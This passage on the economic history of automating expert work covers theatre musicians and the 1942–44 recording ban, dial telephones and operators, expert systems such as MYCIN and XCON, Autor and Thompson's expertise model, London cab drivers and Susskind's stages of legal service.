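A recording can turn a performance into a product that a company copies and sells without the performer. As with the tape that ran a record-playback lathe, the expert has to do the work only once. The media scholar Tim Anderson explains in 99% Invisible's *The Day the Music Stopped* that musicians control their output when they play live but give up that control when they make a record.

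Musicians had steady work accompanying silent films from the theatre pit. In 1926 Warner Brothers introduced Vitaphone, which synchronised a film with a phonograph disc, and a year later Fox demonstrated a way to record sound on the film itself. In *The Musicians and Petrillo*, Robert Leiter (1953) shows why theatre owners switched so quickly. An orchestra of 15 players, each earning $60 a week, cost $46,800 a year. Sound equipment for a large theatre cost at most $15,000, less than four months of the orchestra's wages, although it also had running costs.

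Estimates of how many musicians worked in theatres before sound films range from 22,000, in the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *American Federation of Musicians*, to 30,000, in Exhibitors Herald World (1929), a cinema trade paper. Leiter counts just over 19,000 in 1929, fewer than 14,000 in 1930 and 4,100 in 1934. The musicians' union later said that 20,000 had lost their jobs within two years of the first talking picture. That seems too fast, but the eventual loss was about that large. The Depression added to the losses. Film studios created only about 200 jobs for musicians, at $500 a week, and few theatre players were good enough to get one.

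Locals of the American Federation of Musicians in Chicago, Seattle and elsewhere went on strike in 1928 but did not stop theatres from laying off musicians, according to Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs. the Talkies*. By 1931 the union's president, Joseph Weber, admitted that a strike could not close a single theatre. Some locals wanted members to refuse to record for films, because studios could not make a soundtrack without musicians. Weber thought it was impossible to block new technology permanently, and feared that studios would offer the best players yearly salaries to leave the union.

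He tried to persuade audiences instead. From 1929 the union bought advertisements against "canned music" in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. Some showed a sinister robot musician, as described in Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. More than three million people sent in coupons to join the Music Defense League, which cost the union nearly $1 million over two years. Leiter believes that the campaign slowed the job losses, but offers little evidence. Theatre owners cared more about the cost of an orchestra than about coupons that were free to sign.

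### The recording ban of 1942–44

James Petrillo, who led the Chicago musicians and became the union's national president in 1940, thought that recording differed from other automation because musicians made the product that replaced them. The problem had spread to radio by 1937, when barely a tenth of the country's 600 commercial stations employed musicians, according to Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*. That year Petrillo barred Chicago musicians from recording without permission, but the restriction cost them about $150,000 in wages and some record companies left the city.

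A recording ban in one city was easy to avoid, so in August 1942 Petrillo imposed one nationwide. Union musicians could still play live, including on the radio, but could not make records. In February 1943 the union offered to end the ban if record companies paid a fixed royalty into a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone would control, and asked the National War Labor Board to order musicians back to work, according to Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening*.

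Decca settled in September 1943, and smaller record companies soon followed. WorldHistory.us gives the royalty as between a quarter of a cent and two cents a record, so a record that sold 100,000 copies would have raised between $250 and $2,000. The two largest companies, RCA and Columbia, held out until November 1944, when they feared that Decca would take their customers as wartime limits on record-making materials eased.

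The fund paid unemployed musicians, mostly to give free public concerts, and the royalties did not go to the people who had played on the records. Petrillo had told senators in 1943 that "we are not interested in making Paul Whiteman richer than he is", according to NAB Reports (1943), a broadcasters' bulletin. Whiteman was a famous bandleader, and Petrillo wanted to use the demand for stars like him to create work for other musicians.

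Many recording musicians were not stars, though, and they had gone 27 months without recording wages. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) calls Petrillo their enemy and says the ban cost them millions of dollars. Both views of the fund are reasonable. Recording musicians supplied the bargaining power and bore much of the cost, but theatre musicians had lost their jobs to records and films that a few colleagues had been paid to make.

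### How dial switching replaced telephone operators

Until the 1920s most telephone callers had to ask an operator to connect them. The operator sat at a switchboard and plugged a wire into the socket for the right line. The work was quick and demanding, and it grew faster than the number of subscribers. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and almost 50 million for 10,000.

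Automatic switching let callers connect their own calls. Turning a dial sent electrical pulses to the telephone exchange, where they moved a series of switches to complete the line. Inventors had developed the system by the early 1890s, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, began adopting it only in the late 1910s, when the cost of operators in large cities was rising rapidly. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of its network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. AT&T spent two or three years preparing an exchange, then switched it to dial in a few minutes.

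In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used these sudden changeovers to study what happened to workers. Operators made up about 2 per cent of working women in the US in 1920, and about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.

Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that switched to dial service by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not, because a simple comparison of women before and after the switch would mix its effects with those of everything else that changed in those decades. City size largely determined when a city switched, so they adjusted for it. Some of the remaining differences in timing were close to accidental. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until 1939.

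Tracing operators was harder, because many women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had built online to find more than 27,000 operators in two successive censuses. They compared these women with other working women of similar age and family background from the same neighbourhoods, and checked how the gap between the two groups differed between cities with and without dial service.

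### Older operators and younger women

After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Existing operators were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators a decade later than they would have been without the change. Because most would have left the job within ten years anyway, this drop was equal to about a third of the extra chance that an operator had of still being in the job, compared with similar women in other work.

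Women over 25 suffered most and were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Among incumbents of all ages who still had a job, dial service raised by about 10 percentage points the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation. This figure is based on the typical pay of each occupation, so it misses any pay cuts within an occupation.

Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. Their overall employment rate barely changed. Telephone operating jobs equal to about 1.5 per cent of young women's employment disappeared, but restaurant work grew by about 0.8 per cent of their employment and typing and secretarial work by about 0.5 per cent. Women in their early twenties often found office jobs that paid about as well as telephone operating, while teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less.

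There is no sign that young women's employment collapsed as operator jobs did, but the estimates are not precise enough to prove that nobody lost out. A fall in employment about as large as the loss of operator jobs is unlikely but possible, and wages could have risen or fallen by as much as 10 per cent without the change showing up clearly.

Experience explains much of the difference between the two groups. An operator of 30 might have spent ten years learning the switchboard and earning her place at a company that was often the only telephone employer in town. Much of what she knew was of no use to other employers. A girl of 15 had not yet put any time into the job and could learn to type instead. Companies still needed operators for long-distance and emergency calls and gave those jobs to more experienced women, but there were not enough jobs for all of them.

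The young women's recovery also depended on demand from other employers. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, for example, which Feigenbaum and Gross count as new work even though stenographers already existed. They suggest that employers had wanted such workers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for them. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, however, young women's employment did fall after the change, and manufacturing cities also adjusted less well.

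### What made a bargain possible

Control of entry helped only when employers needed the people the union controlled. Employers needed printers in the 1890s because the Linotype worked best with a trained compositor. The musicians' union represented nearly all professional players, but this gave it little power over theatres that had already bought sound equipment and far more over studios that wanted to make new recordings. AT&T chose and trained its own operators, and up to 40 per cent of them left each year, so it could cut their numbers partly by hiring fewer. Company-run unions had replaced the operators' independent ones in the early 1920s, before most cities switched to automatic exchanges.

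Timing mattered almost as much. The printers made their rules when there were fewer than 100 typesetting machines, and Powers agreed to a settlement in New York soon after learning that the *Daily News* could print without him. At Wapping, the company had its plant and its replacement workers ready before the strike began. Petrillo imposed his ban about fifteen years after sound came to films, too late to save the theatre orchestras but early enough to get money from a record industry that was still growing.

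A bargain also needed money that both sides could identify. New York publishers could pay for lifetime jobs out of the wages they would save as printers retired. Record companies sold a product that could be counted, so the musicians' union could ask for a fraction of a cent on each copy. Hollywood's writers and actors had a similar kind of product when they negotiated about AI in 2023. AT&T also had money to share, since telephone rates usually went up when a city got dial service. The company used its investment to justify the increase, but the operators had no independent union to claim any of the money.

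## Expert systems, 1965–1990

Expert systems, programs that give advice on a narrow subject using knowledge collected from specialists, were the first serious attempt to build a machine that could apply a specialist's knowledge to new cases. Selling a doctor's knowledge as a product required such a machine because different patients need different advice, whereas a record plays the same performance to every listener.

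Work on expert systems began at Stanford University in 1965 with DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Stanford later produced MYCIN, which the AI pioneer Allen Newell called the "granddaddy of expert systems" in his *Foreword* to a history of the program, though MYCIN's builders gave that honour to DENDRAL. By 1985 expert systems were a business. Time's *How to Clone an Expert* describes an AI conference in Los Angeles that drew 10,000 people, including investment bankers and military officers. A similar meeting five years earlier had drawn 900 academics. Most of the systems on display in Los Angeles started at $50,000.

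### How a rule-based program reaches a conclusion

The two main parts of an expert system are a collection of if-then rules about the subject and an inference program, which selects the rules that apply to a case and combines their conclusions. Because the two parts are separate, a company could sell the inference program as an empty "shell" for customers to fill with their own rules.

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers began developing in 1972, advised doctors on treating serious infections. It had about 500 rules. The second rule below follows MYCIN's Rule 27, as Time describes it. The first rule and all the numbers are simplified for illustration:

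1. If the organism grew without oxygen but not with it, then it is anaerobic (0.8).
2. If the organism is anaerobic, rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), then it is *Bacteroides* (0.6).

The program starts with the question of what the organism might be and looks for rules that could answer it. This is called backward chaining. One of these rules, rule 2, needs three facts. The program can get the first from rule 1, and it prompts the doctor to type in the laboratory results for the other two.

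The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). If the doctor is sure of the laboratory results, rule 1 gives a certainty of 0.8 that the organism is anaerobic. The program multiplies the strength of rule 2 by the certainty of its weakest condition, so the certainty of *Bacteroides* is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a third rule, based on where the infection started, independently supports *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.4, the program adds 40 per cent of the remaining doubt, giving 0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.69.

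Specialists supplied these numbers, which look like probabilities, as judgements of how strongly one fact supported another. Nobody had counted how many patients with such an organism turned out to have *Bacteroides*. But the method had the advantage that a doctor could ask MYCIN for the rules behind its advice.

### Interviewing the expert

The people who wrote the rules for expert systems called themselves knowledge engineers, a term that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits to Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on DENDRAL. Frederick Taylor's assistants had watched and timed workers, but knowledge engineers needed experts to explain what they knew.

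Experts' first answers were often not much use. Experts tended to begin with the textbook version of their work, as Pankuch (1984) explains in a review of *The Fifth Generation*, which Feigenbaum co-wrote, so the engineer then had to watch what they did with real problems. Typically, the engineer turned the expert's explanation of a case into rules, ran the program on another case and showed the expert the result. If the advice was wrong, they looked for the faulty or missing rule, fixed it and tried again. This process took longer than any other part of building a system.

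The MYCIN project drew on many more people than Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the program, though Time credits the rules to him and says he boiled down everything he knew. Stanley Cohen, one of the Stanford doctors involved, acknowledged in a grant application that any one expert might supply only part of the rules, and proposed using many. He also expected the interviews to show where experts used different criteria.

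### MYCIN and the doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult past cases. The team gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a junior doctor) and a medical student, and asked each to choose drugs before knowing which organism was responsible. The comparison also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

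Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 1 of 10 |
| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 55.5% on average | 0 or 1 of 10 each |
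| Resident | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN also avoided unnecessary drugs. The patients' own doctors had given two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, and the best of the Stanford specialists received 50. The blinded design makes this unusually good evidence for its time. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than a specialist, but they do support the more modest conclusion that a program could match specialists on a narrow task. The evaluators rejected more than a third of even the top-rated prescriptions, which shows how much the experts disagreed.

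MYCIN never entered regular medical use. Cohen's application had described it giving advice at all hours to any doctor with a computer terminal and a telephone, but few doctors had a terminal. Hospitals kept their records in a form the program could not read, so someone had to type in the details. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, shows a doctor answering one typed question after another to get advice that a colleague might give in a short conversation.

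It was also unclear who would be responsible if the program's advice harmed a patient. Yu and colleagues left open the legal questions, the cost, and whether doctors would accept the program. A doctor's licence made the doctor answerable for a prescription, however well the program had scored in a trial.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, had a problem better suited to rules. Customers could order its machines in a huge number of combinations, some of which would not work. DEC's technical editors checked every order and wrote assembly instructions, but they could not keep up. After DEC failed to automate the job with ordinary programs, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built an expert system to do it, later known as XCON.

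XCON worked forwards from the order, adding and arranging parts until it had a complete design. It was easier to check than a medical program, because DEC could see whether the assembled computer worked. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON saved DEC $25 million a year.

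The first version of XCON, delivered in 1980, had about 750 rules, but the number kept growing. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put it at 6,200 and said that about half of the rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC designed a new programming language for its successor. It is unclear whether the $25 million allowed for any of this work.

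XCON took over the editors' checking but created a new task, keeping the rules up to date. DEC therefore had to keep paying people who understood the computers.

### Forty-four years at Campbell Soup

The Campbell Soup Company sterilised canned food in large cookers. Aldo Cimino, one of the people who understood the cookers best, was about to retire after 44 years. In 1985 the company built an expert system from his knowledge with help from Texas Instruments. Oravec writes in *Canning Knowledge* that the system was reportedly meant to replace Cimino, as an alternative to training apprentices.

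Oravec says the system worked out how long to cook the food. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems*, the text of an exhibition from the time, says it diagnosed faults in the cookers. The museum's version is probably right, since it reproduces one of the system's rules. Simplified, the rule is that if the temperature in a certain cooling spray is wrong and the control signals are correct but the valve has not opened, the valve is faulty.

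Unlike MYCIN, this was a small system. The museum notes that its backward-chaining design needed relatively few rules and was most common in software costing less than $1,000. A factory could run copies on every shift and keep using them after Cimino left, but somebody still had to inspect the cooker and repair the valve. The system could not learn from new equipment as an apprentice would have, so Campbell had preserved what Cimino knew in 1985 but had not trained anyone to build on it.

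Some systems saved labour more directly. According to the museum, NASA's NAVEX let one person run a space shuttle navigation console that had needed three.

### Knowledge for sale

Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck made the boldest case for selling expertise in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. Japan had announced a ten-year plan, with about $450 million of government money, to build computers that could reason and converse. In a magazine version of the book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) called knowledge a "miracle product" that Japan would "package and sell" as other countries sold energy, food or manufactured goods. They predicted that a new form of power, made up of facts, skills and "codified experience", would be "for sale" to anyone who wanted it.

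They expected the new computers to make knowledge workers more productive "by orders of magnitude", and explicitly included professionals as well as billing clerks. In a 1983 review, John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, noted their forecast that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s.

A scathing review in The New York Review of Books pointed out that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. It compared the book's promises with those made in 1958, when two other AI pioneers wrote that machines could already think, learn and create. The reviewer also asked how society would provide for people who lost their work to machines, a question that enthusiasts for "mechanical" doctors had not answered.

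The reviewer was right to doubt the timetable. The Japanese project ended in the 1990s without producing a mass-market thinking machine. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that companies could sell expertise as software, but mostly wrong about how soon this would happen and which technology would make it possible.

### Why the market shrank

For a few years large companies built expert systems quickly. Time reported that IBM had 50 in use, while the chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. These counts included both major projects and small programs on personal computers, and did not show how many of the systems were worth having. *Technology transfer and the evolution of knowledge engineering* stated that nobody had a clear idea of the overall balance of success and failure.

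Expert systems were expensive to build because experts had to be interviewed, and expensive to maintain because the rules had to be rewritten. They were also brittle, failing badly on cases their rules didn't cover. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, blamed unrealistic expectations and warned that the rules did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. Faced with an unfamiliar disease, a program with rules only for infections would keep looking for an infection, whereas a doctor could admit to not recognizing the disease and call a colleague.

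Brittleness made liability harder to settle. An airline or hospital could accept a program that was sometimes wrong if people could tell when to distrust it, but a brittle system might give bad advice in the same confident form as good advice. Fear of lawsuits may have put some buyers off, although the evidence for problems of cost and upkeep is much stronger.

Ordinary business problems also contributed to the decline. Many AI companies sold software for costly specialised computers, and by the late 1980s customers could run similar programs on cheap personal computers. At a 2018 meeting, the industry's pioneers discussed company leadership and the difficulty of attracting business managers, as well as the complexity of the systems (Computer History Museum, 2020). The companies declined faster than the technique did. In *Knowledge Science and Technology*, Gaines expected AI methods to keep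 spreading into mainstream software, and many business programs still use if-then rules.

### Do experts follow rules?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineering professor, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they argued that people use rules mainly while they are learning. A learner driver might change gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver, having met thousands of similar situations, responds to the sound and feel of the engine without thinking. An expert whose interviewer insists on rules has to fall back on the ones beginners use, so a program built from them would be competent at best.

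Their evidence included a chess test in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, had to add up numbers read aloud about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong players rely more on recognising positions than on conscious calculation. But the test involved only one player, and it does not show that a machine has to work the same way to play as well.

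MYCIN is a more direct test of the claim that rules can produce only mediocre advice, and its score counts against that claim. Gaines recalls that in the mid-1980s people in the field felt that critics such as Dreyfus had been proved wrong. That conclusion was premature, because somebody had already examined the patient and decided which facts mattered before MYCIN received a written summary. The Dreyfus brothers' argument applies best to that earlier stage, which the test left out.

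The anthropologist Diana Forsythe made a different criticism of knowledge engineering in *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), after long fieldwork among people who built expert systems. When she asked them about their own work, they described solving problems and writing programs, but left out the meetings, phone calls and other dealings with people that took up much of their day. They made similar omissions when they studied experts. The engineers said their systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff" and considered this a technical fault. Forsythe thought it came partly from their unexamined assumptions about what counted as knowledge.

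Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, summarises two of Forsythe's complaints, that engineers ignored tacit knowledge and that they let a single expert stand for a whole field. Roy replies that the engineers may have understood knowledge better than their programs suggested, since the languages for writing rules restricted what they could express. This is a fair defence, but customers still got programs that lacked the missing knowledge. The Campbell system had the same weakness if other workers knew things about the cookers that Cimino did not.

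By about 1990, professional work looked much safer than it had to Feigenbaum and McCorduck. Many knowledge engineers now aimed to support experts instead of replacing them, and in a 1993 lecture Abbott treated software as a threat mainly to routine work. Polanyi's paradox seemed to make the rest hard to automate.

### Learning from examples

That conclusion depended on the expert having to state the rules. Some researchers were already trying rule induction, in which a program derives rules from past cases.

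Suppose a factory has records of 100 cooker breakdowns, each with the temperature, the position of the valve and the cause an engineer eventually found. The program tests which question best separates the causes. If the valve was shut in 40 breakdowns and caused 38 of them, its position makes a good first question. The program then looks for the next most useful question within each group. In this way it produces a set of if-then rules from the records, without anyone having to dictate them.

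Bloomfield complained in *More comments on rule induction* that two of the method's advocates, Ivan Bratko and Donald Michie, had answered only three of his seven objections and avoided the philosophical ones. In practice, people still have to choose which facts to record, and an expert has to supply the right answers. In the cooker example, the program cannot discover that old valves fail more often if nobody recorded the valve's age.

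Neural networks, which learn by adjusting many numerical settings, did not need to produce readable rules at all. In the 1980s they had too little data and computing power to replace most expert systems, but they offered a way round the knowledge engineer's main problem because experts could supply answers instead of rules.

Learning from examples meant losing the explanations that MYCIN could give, and it did not settle whose judgement to copy. In three of the ten meningitis cases, at least half of the outside specialists rejected MYCIN's treatment. A program trained on one specialist's answers would have contradicted some of the others.

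## Clerks, professionals and office software, 1980–2018

Knowledge engineers struggled to find rules for expert judgement, but much ordinary office work already followed explicit rules. A bookkeeper enters each payment in the right account, adds up the columns and compares the total with the bank statement. Programmers could specify these steps in advance, so software took them over as computers became cheap. Economists call a task routine if it follows explicit rules, however long a person takes to learn them.

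In their 2025 paper *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson used an AI model to classify the tasks in official US job descriptions. Routine tasks fell from 50 per cent of all tasks in 1977 to 32 per cent in 2018. They made up 66 per cent of the tasks that disappeared between those years and 17 per cent of the new ones. Most new tasks were abstract, such as analysing information or solving problems.

Employment fell in occupations made up largely of routine tasks, but pay often held up, and in some it rose sharply. This puzzled economists, because if computers had simply reduced the demand for these workers, their pay should have fallen too.

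### Two kinds of clerk

Bookkeeping and accounting clerks did a great deal of routine work in 1980, and so did stock and inventory clerks, who keep track of goods. Anyone who had only counted the tasks that computers could do would have expected the two occupations to fare about equally. They went in opposite directions, as Autor and Thompson's figures show (pay is per hour, adjusted for inflation):

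| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Stock clerks earned more than bookkeepers in 1980. By 2018 bookkeepers earned 46 per cent more than stock clerks.

The difference came from the tasks that computers left to people. Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic, so clerks spent more of their time tracing discrepancies and solving problems, which takes training. In stockrooms, software and handheld scanners took over the hardest part of the job, tracking goods and calculating prices, and left mostly counting, weighing and shelving.

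Autor and Thompson argue that automation changes how many people can do a job, as well as the demand for it. Changes in demand alone do not explain these figures well. Lower demand for bookkeepers should have reduced their pay, and the growth of online shopping, which needed many more warehouse workers, should have raised the pay of stock clerks.

### How the model works

The model ranks expert tasks from 0 to 1 by the expertise they require. A worker with expertise e can do every expert task up to e and none above it. Anyone can do generic tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, and by assumption no machine will take them over. A job at level j consists of some generic tasks and every expert task up to j. Machines can do every expert task up to m, and m rises as technology improves.

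Whoever holds a job has to do everything in it that machines don't, not just the parts they know how to do. A worker therefore qualifies if e ≥ j, meaning the worker has all the necessary expertise, or if m ≥ j, meaning machines now supply it.

The model spreads expertise evenly across workers, so the top 40 per cent qualify for a job at level 0.6. Suppose machines can do everything up to 0.5. As they advance towards 0.6, people in the job hand over more of its simpler tasks and concentrate on the rest. Each produces more, and pay rises. When machines reach 0.6, they take over the last expert task. Everyone now qualifies, new workers move in, and pay drops at once to the level of other jobs that need no expertise.

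The same advance raises pay in a job at level 0.8, where a task at 0.6 was one of the simpler ones. Bookkeepers were in roughly this position, while stock clerks had just lost their last expert task. Printers had been in a similar position to bookkeepers when the Linotype took over handling type but not the rest of their craft.

In the model, automation always increases total output but never makes everybody better off, because some workers always lose the extra pay they used to earn for their expertise.

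The model explains the bookkeepers' pay better than it explains their loss of half a million jobs. In its formal version, the number of people in a job that still needs expertise stays the same, falling only relative to the number in jobs that have just opened up. This result assumes that customers buy much more of a service when it becomes cheaper. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that demand for bookkeeping may instead have been limited, so that companies needed fewer clerks as each became more productive. That is plausible, since a company needs its accounts done only once, but it would not explain why the remaining clerks earned more.

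### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

To test the model on the whole economy, Autor and Thompson needed to measure the expertise in thousands of tasks without consulting specialists in every trade, so they used the words in job descriptions. Specialists tend to have short names for things they often discuss. An economist can say "elasticity" to a colleague but needs a sentence to explain it to someone outside the field. A job description that contains rare words found in only a few subjects therefore probably describes expert work.

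Autor and Thompson took word frequencies from a guide to the texts used in American schools and colleges. On its scale, "color" scores 61 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. They averaged the scores of the words in each task, then the scores of the tasks in each occupation, and reversed the scale so that a higher number meant more expertise.

The job descriptions came from two government databases, one from 1977 and one from 2018, which often word the same task differently. Autor and Thompson therefore used software that converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for descriptions that have similar meanings. A 1977 task with no close match in 2018 counted as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 counted as added. File clerks, for example, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering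 it into computers. Proofreaders lost simple tasks, such as placing the proof and the original side by side on a reading board, so their remaining tasks required more expertise on average.

The measure overrates "mop", an inexpert word that is rare in print, and underrates physicists, whose task of devising "procedures for physical testing of materials" uses only common words. Among managers, higher scores went with slightly lower pay, apparently because managers' job descriptions are vague. Autor and Thompson suspect this matters less when they compare an occupation with itself over time.

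### Results for 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson measured differences in expertise in standard deviations, a measure of how widely occupations vary. Proofreaders and electricians are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. An occupation with one standard deviation more expertise paid about 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 per cent more in 2018. Among occupations whose workers had similar education, it paid about 14 per cent more in 1980 and 17 per cent more in 2018.

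More surprisingly, the model predicts that pay and employment move in opposite directions when the expertise an occupation requires changes, because fewer people can do more expert work. In the data, an increase in required expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 2 per cent higher pay and 5 per cent lower employment. When an occupation instead gained 10 per cent more tasks of the same average expertise, there was more work to do, and pay rose by about 3 per cent and employment by 14 per cent.

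These patterns do not prove that automation was the cause, because companies add and remove tasks for many reasons. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks after 1977. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks earned similar pay in 1980. Autor and Thompson's lecture slides show that losing routine tasks would have raised average expertise by about two standard deviations for accounting clerks and lowered it by about as much for payroll clerks. Across 300 occupations, pay grew faster where the predicted change in expertise was positive and slower where it was negative. This is good evidence for the model's account of pay and a convincing answer to the puzzle of routine jobs.

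The evidence on employment is weaker. In the same test, predicted changes in expertise had almost no relationship with employment until Autor and Thompson removed four occupations in which employment had collapsed: telephone operators, lathe and milling machine operators, some textile machine operators, and some office machine operators. They also had to leave out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because every task in those jobs counted as routine, which left no tasks to measure.

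Three of the four removed occupations are modern versions of trades with a long history of mechanisation, so they are hard to dismiss as oddities. Autor and Thompson point out that the model assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do, so it applies to partial automation. When machines take over nearly all of a job's tasks, the job disappears rather than opening up to less expert workers.

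These results have two further limits as a guide to what will happen to particular workers. First, changes in expertise explain only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations. Second, average pay can rise without anybody getting a raise. If a company employs one clerk at $10 an hour and another at $18, and dismisses the first, its average pay rises from $14 to $18. Autor and Thompson could not tell with confidence how much of the change in pay came from changes in the pay of people already in an occupation and how much from changes in who worked there, and they call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

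### Satellite navigation and London's taxi drivers

Taxi driving is a clear case of a machine supplying the expert part of a job. Satellite navigation finds the route, leaving the driver only the driving, which most adults can do. According to Autor and Thompson's slides, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by 249 per cent between 1980 and 2018, with most of the growth after 2000, while employment in other occupations rose by 49 per cent. Drivers' hourly pay grew by 16 per cent, slightly less than the 20 per cent for other workers.

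Since the nineteenth century, London has legally required black-cab drivers to pass an exam called the Knowledge, for which they memorise about 25,000 streets and, according to Hiiraan Online (2018), 100,000 landmarks. Passing takes an average of three years. The New York Times (2014) described the exam as possibly the hardest test in the world, and noted that a part of the brain important for memory is larger in London taxi drivers than in most people.

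Drivers of minicabs (private-hire cars) do not have to take the exam and can get a licence in about three months. Passing the exam gives cab drivers the sole right to pick up passengers who hail them in the street or wait at taxi ranks. Motherboard explains that customers have to book a minicab in advance. This rule protected cab drivers well when booking meant telephoning an office. After Uber came to London in 2012, a passenger could book a minicab by phone app almost as quickly as they could hail a cab, and the driver could follow directions on a screen.

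Over three years, the number of private-hire drivers rose by more than a third to over 92,000, while the number of black-cab drivers stayed at around 25,000, according to the NZ Herald. The cab drivers' trade association, which was campaigning against Uber, estimated that the company had cut their earnings by about 10 per cent. The association had a reason to exaggerate, but the model predicts falling pay and easier entry. Quartz's *A London taxi driver needs to memorize 25,000 streets* reported a 20 per cent drop in applications to study the Knowledge.

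Uber's lower fares and easy booking probably mattered at least as much as satellite navigation, which drivers could buy before 2012. The law also shaped the adjustment. *Expertise* treats the expertise a job requires as a matter of technology, but *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that it can also depend on regulation, such as licensing. London kept the Knowledge as a condition of driving a black cab, so newcomers entered a neighbouring occupation. The exam no longer protects black-cab drivers from competition, because these newcomers compete for many of the same passengers.

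Cab drivers argue that the Knowledge still makes them better at the job. TaxiPoint, a trade publication, says that no algorithm has consistently matched a trained driver's local expertise in real London conditions. Some passengers may well agree and pay more for that expertise. Richard Tracey, a Conservative member of the London Assembly, called the requirement "outdated and archaic in an age of sat-navs" and wanted to reduce it so that cabs could compete.

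### Susskind's five stages of legal service

Satellite navigation sells expertise to drivers, who still have to make the journey. Legal software can go further and sell the finished product to the client. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, argued in his 2008 book *The End of Lawyers?* that nearly all legal services would pass through five stages. Ghost Digest's *IT & the Lawyer* summarises most of them from one of his speeches. For a will, they might look like this:

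1. **Bespoke:** A lawyer writes a will for one client and never reuses it.
2. **Standardised:** The lawyer starts from a checklist or a standard form.
3. **Systematised:** The firm's software assembles the document from the client's details and sends reminders.
4. **Packaged:** Staff with no legal training can issue the will, without giving any real advice.
5. **Commoditised:** Customers can get much the same will from competing suppliers, often online.

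A review of the book in the Law Gazette explains why the last stage is bad for sellers. Once two firms offer the same commoditised service, competition pushes its price towards the cost of making another copy, which is almost nothing online. The reviewer concluded that a firm should try to keep its service at the packaged stage.

According to infolaw, Susskind thought most lawyers had little wish to move through these stages, but that clients would push them to and some competitors would move first. He expected lawyers who gave bespoke advice on unusual problems to survive. He also expected a growing role for "legal knowledge engineers", who would organise legal knowledge for others to use, much as the builders of expert systems had tried to do.

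One reader told the Law Gazette in 2008 that this was "utter tosh", because very few legal tasks suited mass production and home-made wills always ended in disaster. The claim about wills was probably too gloomy, since lawyers see the wills that go wrong more often than those that work. Binary Law's *Is the law a can of beans? (reprise)* lists standard wills, property transfers and divorces as services that companies were already selling in commoditised form. But the reader had identified a real problem, because someone with an unusual family or business may not realise that a standard will is unsuitable, and a simple form may not warn them.

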